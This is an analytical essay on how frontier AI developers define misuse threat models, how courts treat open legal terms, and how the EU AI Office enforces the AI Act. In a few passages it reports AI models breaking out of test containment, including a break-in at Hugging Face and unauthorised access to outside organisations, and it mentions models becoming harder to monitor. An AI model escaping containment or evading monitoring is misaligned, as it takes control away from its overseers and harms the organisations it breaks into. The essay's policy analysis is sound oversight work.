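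The best threshold for severe harm depends on how harm is distributed in each field, but OpenAI applies one definition to both biology and cybercrime. A very high threshold makes sense for biology, where a few extreme events could account for nearly all the expected deaths, but much less sense for cybercrime, where many moderate attacks may do most of the damage.

Death tolls are also difficult to predict. Whether a blackout kills 200 people or 2,000 may depend on the weather and on how much generator fuel hospitals have, which neither the attacker nor the developer controls. A company that excludes the blackout because it estimated 800 deaths is relying heavily on a rough guess. It would be safer to write the profile first and use the estimated severity to decide how much testing to do, since a developer can correct a low score later more easily than it can notice a scenario it never wrote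 down.

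## Have developers used the latitude to choose narrow threat models?

In some respects, they have. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and both companies' biological thresholds don't cover trained groups that want to make a known weapon. But developers have also tightened controls before they were sure a model was dangerous. Three of the five companies compared here wrote their first frameworks before NIST published its first draft on misuse, so NIST's vague wording can't be the reason for what those early versions left out.

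### What the five frameworks cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or revised a safety framework between April and July 2026. The table draws on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's two frameworks and Meta's scaling framework. For xAI, it uses the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of one model. "Thresholds" in the table means capability thresholds.

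| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thresholds | Thresholds | Listed since May 2026, without thresholds |
| Anthropic | Thresholds | No threshold in its main policy | No threshold in its main policy |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Meta | Covered | Covered | Not among its three risk areas |
| xAI | Tested | Tested | Tested |

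The companies also start their analysis in different places. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind looked for the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm, then set each threshold at the minimum abilities those paths require. That leaves the company to decide which paths are the main ones. Meta's framework begins with particular catastrophes and works back to scenarios that could lead to them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented this framework as broader and more rigorous than the one it replaced.

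xAI has changed its approach more than once. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) warned that AI could make chemical, biological or cyber weapons easier for "bad actors" to develop, a phrase that covers both a bored teenager and a government laboratory. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) promised quantitative thresholds. In June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) organised its testing around the model's behaviour, such as how easily users can get past its safeguards, its tendency to deceive, and its skill at hacking. A company can measure behaviour more easily than criminals' intentions. But it still needs to know who the attackers are to judge how much a given behaviour matters.

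### The missing attacker in biology

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their biological attackers in enough detail for a close comparison.

| Threshold | Attacker | Stage of the attack | Help from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice with basic relevant technical training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful", compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it | Significant |
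| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or a model that operates the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle | Enables the work |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | From design to release | Replaces one of a few hundred top specialists, compared with the AI of 2023 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure the model's help against a fixed baseline of older tools. OpenAI's High threshold concerns creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. This slight difference may matter little in practice, because OpenAI tests its models on five stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to release.

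The more important gap is that neither company has a threshold for a strong attacker who wants a known weapon, such as a trained group that could make a recognised agent but keeps failing at one step. Both pair a weak attacker with a known weapon and a strong attacker with a new one. NIST's Appendix D, by contrast, suggests that developers consider an organised group and an individual with PhD-level expertise alongside the novice. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI puts a model that gives experts minor help, or "lowers barriers to experts", in the lowest of three tiers.

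The companies could reply that experts can already make known weapons, so a model adds little. They could also point out that a model able to help novices needs safeguards, which then apply to everyone. The second reply is fairly strong for today's leading models. But safeguards that stop a student may not stop a funded team with months to get around them. Anthropic recommends a higher standard of protection for its novel-weapons threshold because it expects more capable attackers at that level. A trained group seeking a known weapon would face only the lower standard.

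States have also become less prominent in Anthropic's weapons thresholds. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to the changelog in Anthropic (2026). The current table has no row for this threshold. In the row on automated research, Anthropic recommends protecting against users backed by leading states.

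### The hospital gang and the lowest cyber tier

A model that helped the gang extort hospitals would probably fall into OpenAI's lowest tier for cyber offence, which includes models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" by known methods. One of the tier's examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. The second tier requires substantial uplift to small organisations, for instance through automation. This second tier corresponds to the Preparedness Framework's High level, the first at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before release.

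*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold vague and objected that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI could answer that its definition covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by" automation, so a model that removed them in another way could still qualify, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

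According to the same critique, this kind of misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small incidents would probably come before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a reasonable argument for a narrower threat model, but it fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot withdraw them. Even when the company can withdraw the model, the early incidents would still harm their victims, such as hospitals.

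Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a hospital attack is far less severe than that. Anthropic does work on cyber misuse, as its study of 832 banned accounts shows, and it says separate documents will cover legal requirements that go beyond this policy. However, its periodic Risk Reports only have to discuss the threats in the policy's table. Anthropic can include cyberattacks in them but has not promised to.

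Meta's 2025 framework, since replaced, set a very high threshold. According to 9to5Mac's *Meta says its future AI models could have ‘catastrophic outcomes’*, Meta was concerned about a model that could break into even the best-protected corporate or government network without human help. A model that could break into only easier targets, such as a regional hospital's network, would not meet that threshold.

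### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Researchers have compared these documents in several ways. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded which elements appeared in twelve companies' policies. All twelve had something on accountability, but only seven covered elicitation, and xAI's was not one of them.

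Elicitation matters here because a company that doesn't try hard to draw out a model's abilities is in effect assuming that its attackers won't either. But a count doesn't measure how hard a company tries, because one sentence on elicitation adds as much to it as a detailed procedure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve frameworks in more depth, using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established risk management standards, with practices adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The study's rationale is that people may expect AI companies to provide a similar level of assurance. AI developers lack the decades of accident data that airlines have, which is a fair objection to the comparison but also a reason to consider more kinds of attacker, since nobody yet knows which will matter most.

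The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies in six domains. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five domains. OpenAI led in the sixth, Risk Assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of external testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

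Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last in the index, which gives some reason to doubt that EU rules will fix the problem. But the index came out in July 2026, a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so a later edition will be a better test.

A lead in Risk Assessment is also better evidence of how a company compares with its rivals than of the danger. In August 2026, a month after the index appeared, OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated one of its models. A company can also publish a good document and not follow it. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reported from company documents that xAI had violated its August 2025 policy almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

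### Three decisions that turned on wording

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories because of how it defined severe harm. It defended the decision by arguing that many of the problems need solutions across society, and cited its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Such laws are useful, as are the company's usage rules and monitoring, but none of them is a test that a model has to pass before release.

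OpenAI could have made persuasion a "research category", a middle option that the same revision created for abilities that fail the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks in this group, but not persuasion. According to thezvi, a response from OpenAI's own o3 model described the company's argument as coherent but strategically unconvincing, and recommended making persuasion at least a research category. A chatbot's response is weak evidence, but the recommendation was sensible.

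The subject returned in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation", one of the EU Code's four mandatory risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists it alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The framework sets three capability tiers for each of those three risks but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The document is a public summary, so the AI Office may have received more. On the public evidence, the Code's mandatory list brought the risk back into OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI has not yet set "appropriate" tiers for it.

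Anthropic's change in May 2025 concerned people who might steal a model from inside the company. Such theft matters for misuse because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled people with inside access who are working for a government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer who decides to sell the weights, or a less skilled employee whom a foreign government is blackmailing.

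Anthropic described this as a "minor revision". The footnote may not have changed any actual security measures. It did not cancel the plans Anthropic had published in October 2024 for an insider threat programme and for requiring several people to authorise access to weights. But it did make the standard easier to meet, because Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences would work against these people. By July 2026 the company was recommending that the whole industry guard against malicious insiders, even chief executives, at the later stage when AI can automate AI research. Anthropic says, however, that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

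In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level, and alleged a breach of California's SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The dispute, which depended on a few lines in a table, was therefore about misalignment rather than misuse, but it tested whether outsiders could hold a developer to its written commitments.

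OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model rated High also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account, notes that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It adds that OpenAI has no robust way to assess long-range autonomy.

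Both sides can find support in the framework. In the cybersecurity row, the risks column mentions long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy, which supports the Midas Project. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims it might make to show that a model is safe. That suggests OpenAI should demonstrate this lack in its safety case, rather than treat it as a reason not to make one. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, at least if OpenAI was using the model widely inside the company.

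OpenAI's reading also has an odd consequence. If the company can't reliably test for autonomy, it can't tell when the safeguards become necessary.

### Acting before the evidence was in

Six months later, OpenAI handled a similar doubt much more cautiously. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later.

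NIST's draft was voluntary, so it could not have obliged OpenAI to do any of this. OpenAI's own framework committed it to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, and the company went further by publishing its doubts and pausing some of the work. According to its newer framework, OpenAI has similarly treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

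According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training. But it took these expensive precautions after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't running this monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

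OpenAI also did not keep to its expected timetable. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it disclosed that Astra might already have reached Critical.

Other developers have taken precautions too. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case about the risk of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and found its assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in certain fields.

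Anthropic's treatment of marginal risk is also stricter than NIST's. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately make that judgement.

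The examples of caution mostly show what companies do once they suspect that a model is dangerous in a way they already track. That caution doesn't compensate for leaving an attacker out of the threat model. OpenAI could say it was unable to rule out the Critical cyber level because it had defined that level in advance, but it has no such definition for manipulation.

### Did open wording cause the gaps?

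Government guidance probably did not cause developers' original choices, because it came later. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third company with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. NIST's first draft came out in July 2024 and the final EU Code a year later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so legislators may have inherited some of the companies' vagueness.

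Open wording could still have allowed the gaps to persist, but competition and the difficulty of studying some threats are also plausible explanations. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, whatever its rivals did. When it replaced that approach in February 2026, it argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. OpenAI says it can't fully investigate nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and more precise guidance wouldn't give it access to classified information.

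Harmful manipulation comes closest to a natural experiment, because the Code names it as a mandatory risk. Google DeepMind and xAI signed the safety chapter, and both cover it. OpenAI also signed, and put it back on its list after dropping persuasion. Meta refused to sign and doesn't include it among its three risk areas. These four cases fit the idea that naming a risk makes companies address it. Anthropic signed too, but its main policy has no threshold for manipulation. Five companies are too few to settle the matter, and Google DeepMind might have covered manipulation without the Code.

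Exact wording has not always constrained companies either, at least when they wrote it themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that the tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer in its policy. It judged the risk minimal, extended the interval to six months, and noted that its methods couldn't yet support confident predictions about the buffer. The precise figures made these lapses easy to see, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but it could also change the figures. A company can't rewrite a regulator's text, but neither NIST nor the EU has specified which misuse attackers every developer must consider, so nobody knows whether such a list would have kept the trained group in developers' threat models.

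## What have courts made of the same words in other fields?

Judges in Germany, the EU and the United States have accepted laws that use terms such as "state of the art", "appropriate" and "unfair". In each case, someone other than the regulated organisation made the final decision on what the term required. But in 2018 an American court refused to enforce an order requiring a company to run a "reasonably designed" security programme.

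### A reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act let them license a plant only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The first court dismissed the claim, but an appeal court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to a higher court.

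Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the wording in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It reasoned that rigid rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back better safeguards as the technology developed, and called them a "regression at the expense of safety". The court admitted that open terms leave a "regulatory deficit", which officials, and judges if somebody sues, have to make up. It added that parliament might have to reconsider its policy if new dangers emerged.

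The court also compared three ways of tying a law to technical progress. *Standardization and the state of the art*, by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, describes much the same three-stage model in use today.

| German standard | How to establish it | Closest term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | Ask what most practitioners accept | Best practice |
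| State of the art | Look at advanced methods, even without general acceptance | State of the art |
| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | Look at current science as well | State of the art, since it includes research |

The first standard is the easiest for a judge to apply, but it lags behind the technology. The second keeps up better, though the court warned that it makes the facts harder to establish.

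The Code's glossary has only two levels, and its "state of the art" covers what German law divides between its upper two. KAN quotes German workplace ordinances that define the state of the art by advanced methods, especially comparable methods that have already succeeded in the field. Fraud trials that only a university has run might not meet that definition but could meet the Code's, so the Code's phrase is more demanding than the same phrase in those ordinances. The Code's lower level is probably weaker than its German counterpart, however, because it depends on what a few AI companies accept rather than on what most of a profession accepts.

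A larger difference is who decides how much risk is tolerable after every precaution has been taken. The German court accepted that nobody could rule out an accident with certainty, and left the decision about this "residual risk" to the executive. Under the Code, each company writes its own criteria first. The German court also required the acceptable probability of an accident to fall as the possible harm grew more serious. It gave no formula, but if officials held expected deaths constant, an accident that would kill 10,000 people would have to be a hundred times less likely than one that would kill 100.

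Later courts left most of the judgement to the licensing authority. *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a statement of claim about another nuclear plant, published by the doctors' campaign group IPPNW, cites a 1985 ruling of the Federal Administrative Court. The court held that judges may not replace the executive's view of a scientific dispute, or the resulting risk estimate, with their own. The open term therefore gave considerable discretion to the state and much less to the operator, who could not build without a licence.

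### "Appropriate" security after a hack

In July 2019, news reports revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) for her fear that criminals would misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which requires "appropriate" security measures. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was at fault. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

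The CJEU's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) was the first judgment to deal specifically with the GDPR's security requirements, according to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). The court held that a successful hack doesn't by itself prove that security was inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it. But it put the burden on the organisation to prove that its measures were appropriate.

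The CJEU accepted that organisations have "some discretion" in choosing those measures. A judge must still look beyond the organisation's intentions and examine the substance of the measures, including how they were applied and what effect they had. An expert's report can't automatically settle the question. Following an approved code of conduct helps the organisation's case, but is only one element of it.

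In this examination, judges must first identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then ask whether the measures suit those risks. If the same test were applied to AI misuse, judges would review the threat model itself in the first stage. A developer that had planned only for novices would have to defend that choice before they considered how well its safeguards worked against novices.

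The judgment doesn't automatically apply to AI developers. The CJEU based the burden of proof on GDPR provisions that make organisations responsible for demonstrating compliance, and the claimant could sue because the GDPR gives victims a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. Still, the CJEU also has the final say on what the AI Act means, and it has rejected the idea that "appropriate" means whatever an organisation sincerely thought was enough.

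### Two American cases that seem to conflict

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, polices data security under a 1914 law that now bans "unfair" business practices. Congress considered listing the unfair practices but decided that businesses would invent new ones. Under a test added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it.

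Hackers broke into the systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, and that at least one hotel used "micros" as both the username and the password for software made by Micros Systems. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required.

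In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case against Wyndham go ahead. It held that a company lacks fair notice of a civil law regulating business only if the law is so vague that it amounts to no rule at all. Under the unfairness test, companies had to weigh the likely harm from poor security against the cost of improving it. The test would leave some borderline cases, but the court thought Wyndham's was far from borderline, particularly after the second hack.

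The court also gave weight to nonbinding documents. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, and warned that hackers try default passwords first. It had also published complaints against other companies, including one that closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. The Third Circuit thought both could have helped Wyndham see the danger, although it conceded that companies in 2008 might not have known to read the complaints. It did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair.

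Somebody at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, which exposed a file with personal details of 9,300 people. A security company downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and falsely claimed that the file was spreading online. It later arranged for the FTC to get the file. The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered it to maintain, for at least 20 years, a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

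In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the FTC's order. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law, then imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC says the programme lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The judge can't tell from the order which expert is right. If the judge requires x anyway, the FTC can come back for y and then z, until the court is in effect running the company. Breaking such an order could cost up to $41,484 a day, so LabMD was entitled to know what it had to do.

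The two rulings can be reconciled because they addressed different questions. The Third Circuit considered whether the FTC could bring a case over a company's past conduct, while the Eleventh considered whether a court could punish a company for disobeying an order about its future conduct. A judge can find that a company's failure to use a firewall was unreasonable, but an order to "be reasonable" is a poor basis for daily fines. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a narrow order, such as one to stop employees installing unauthorised programs, would have survived.

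Boshell wrote in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the decision cast doubt on the FTC's existing orders, which tend to be risk-based and rely on evolving industry standards. Guidance on AI misuse shares these features. An American agency that ordered a developer to write "appropriate" threat profiles could expect the developer to raise the same objection as LabMD. An order to add a profile for a trained group seeking a known weapon, and to test the model against it within 60 days, would be much easier to enforce.

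### When an open term can bind

These cases suggest that an open term can bind when the duty is law, someone is entitled to bring a case, and there is an established practice for the judge to compare with. The duty was law in all four. Harm is the most common reason for bringing a case, but not the only one. The Kalkar owner sued before the reactor was built, and the FTC pursued LabMD although its own administrative judge found no proof of substantial injury or its likelihood.

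The third condition depends on how badly the organisation has behaved. Almost any expert would condemn a hotel network with no firewall, so the court in Wyndham's case didn't need a precise benchmark. In the Eleventh Circuit's example, two competent experts disagreed and the judge had no way to choose between them.

NIST's draft and the British principles fail the first condition because they are voluntary. The AI Act meets it, and the European Commission can bring a case. All three meet the third condition only in part. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for crimes that involve AI agents, finds that industry standards are already emerging for red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits. A developer that released a highly capable model with no red-teaming would therefore be in much the same position as Wyndham. But developers have no settled practice on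 which attackers to include or how much risk to accept. If a developer tested carefully against novices but ignored trained groups, each side could probably find a respectable expert to support it, as in the Eleventh Circuit's example.

That could change as incidents accumulate. Wyndham's position became much weaker after the second hack. Similarly, a developer whose model had already helped a gang attack a hospital would struggle to defend a threat model that still left out such gangs.

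### Voluntary guidance as the standard of care

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards carry weight in American courts when it comes to the standard of care, the level of care legally required of a reasonable developer. Guidance could help set that standard but probably wouldn't settle it alone. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, developers of the most capable models can already be liable if they negligently develop, store or release a system that causes physical harm or property damage. Courts often treat the breach of a relevant safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they also consider failures to meet the industry's safety standards.

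The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that courts already use documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define the standard of care. That framework is finished and covers AI risk in general, so a court might give less weight to NIST's draft on misuse. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, expects judges to assemble the standard from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, because no single federal standard exists.

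Guidance can also protect developers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer could cite compliance with a future NIST standard to show that it hadn't been reckless. Some states have written such protection into law. The Future of Privacy Forum says that Texas offers a safe harbour, while Colorado combines duties with an affirmative defence, which the company has to prove. Following the same framework can therefore protect a company more in one state than another.

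The vague parts of NIST's draft wouldn't help either side much. A developer gains little by proving that it judged its own coverage "adequate", and a victim can't easily prove that the coverage was inadequate. The specific parts are more like the FTC's guidebook. If a company tested novices for only an afternoon, and someone later used its model in a chemical attack, the victims' lawyers could quote NIST's advice on uplift studies.

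Claimants could also quote the company's own files. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for harm done by AI, notes that American product liability law already lets claimants use internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove that a company knew of or could have foreseen a danger. A threat profile that describes hospital extortion but lists no safeguard against it would be damaging evidence. This gives companies a reason to write less down, and since the claimant in an American negligence case normally has the burden of proof, missing records can help the company. The CJEU's rule creates the opposite incentive, because an organisation that has to prove its measures were appropriate needs good records.

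Causation may be the hardest part of a misuse case. A developer would argue that the gang's decision to attack the hospital broke the chain between the model and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when the safeguards were evaded by sophisticated means, because otherwise a company with weak safeguards could benefit from it. The CJEU similarly held that the hackers' crime didn't excuse the Bulgarian agency if the agency's own breach of the GDPR had made the crime possible. But a hospital would also have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack, and the developer could reply that the gang would have switched to a free model. The marginal-risk argument that can remove a scenario from a threat model can also defeat the victim's claim.

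Victims who lose only money face a further obstacle. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* urges courts to widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Until they do, pensioners swindled out of their savings with the help of a chatbot will probably have a weaker claim than patients injured when a hospital's systems fail.

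Judges may also take a long time to reach these questions. The FTC began bringing cases over poor data security in 2005, and companies settled the vast majority of them. In 2015, the Third Circuit was still deciding whether the FTC had the power to bring such cases.

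## Who checks a developer's judgement now?

Of the authorities in Brussels, Washington, California and London, only the European Commission can reject a developer's threat model as too narrow and penalise the developer for keeping it. It has had that power since 2 August 2026, and by the end of November it had questioned several developers but announced no finding against any. California can penalise a company that breaks its own safety framework but can't order the company to write a better one. American federal testers and the UK's AI Security Institute see what developers agree to show them.

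### What the AI Office can read

A signatory of the EU Code gives the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the framework must include the company's criteria for acceptable risk, an estimate of when it will have a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and a description of whether anyone outside the company, including a government, influences its decisions to go ahead. Each update to the framework needs a changelog, so a company can't loosen a risk tier without giving the AI Office a reason.

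Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail, in its Model Report, why it considers the model's risks acceptable, including the safety margin it used. The company must also describe the conditions that would undermine this justification, how it decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

Suppose the company that considered only novices submits a report that documents its low estimate and safety margin well. An AI Office employee who knows the field might notice that every attacker on the list is a novice, and ask why. But if nobody noticed, Measure 7.2 wouldn't help, because a company only has to justify accepting the risks it has identified.

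Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep records of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing a method. These should include, for example, its reason for testing novices for only an afternoon. However, the AI Office sees the records only if it asks for them.

A company that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report, so the Office has to request equivalent evidence under the AI Act. The Office can also consider evidence beyond a signatory's report, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

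### What the AI Office can do about a bad threat model

The Commission acts through the AI Office under four articles of the Act. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the first three. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds the fourth, which is the power to fine. The last column of the table below applies each article to the company with the novice-only list.

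| Article | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Obtain the reasoning behind the list of attackers |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | Test what the model adds to the abilities of a trained group |
| 93 | Request corrective measures | Have the company add safeguards against trained groups, or withdraw the model |
| 101 | Fine the company | Penalise a breach of the Act, or a refusal to cooperate |

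These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. In practice, it would first repeat an unanswered request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

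The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is more than a few extra months of testing would cost.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An official who suspects that trained groups would benefit from the model therefore has to show this first, by testing the model or having independent experts test it. A company that disagrees with the result can go to the EU Court of Justice.

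### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in the EU, had found the supervisors very cooperative until the requests went out.

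Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the safety questions to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients in August, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

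Monitoring might reveal misuse, such as a gang producing hundreds of emails that pretend to come from a payroll office. But Virkkunen's descriptions don't mention which attackers a company considered, or why it left others out. The Article 55 questions may well have covered this. On the public evidence, the AI Office began with the safeguards around a model and left the threat model for later.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over accidents during testing. These were the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

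In November the Commission asked for further information on every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

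The question about changes in risk assessment comes closest to a check on threat modelling. If a company now plans for agents that break out of a test, the AI Office can ask why it didn't before. The Commission's account of 25 November includes neither company's answers nor a conclusion.

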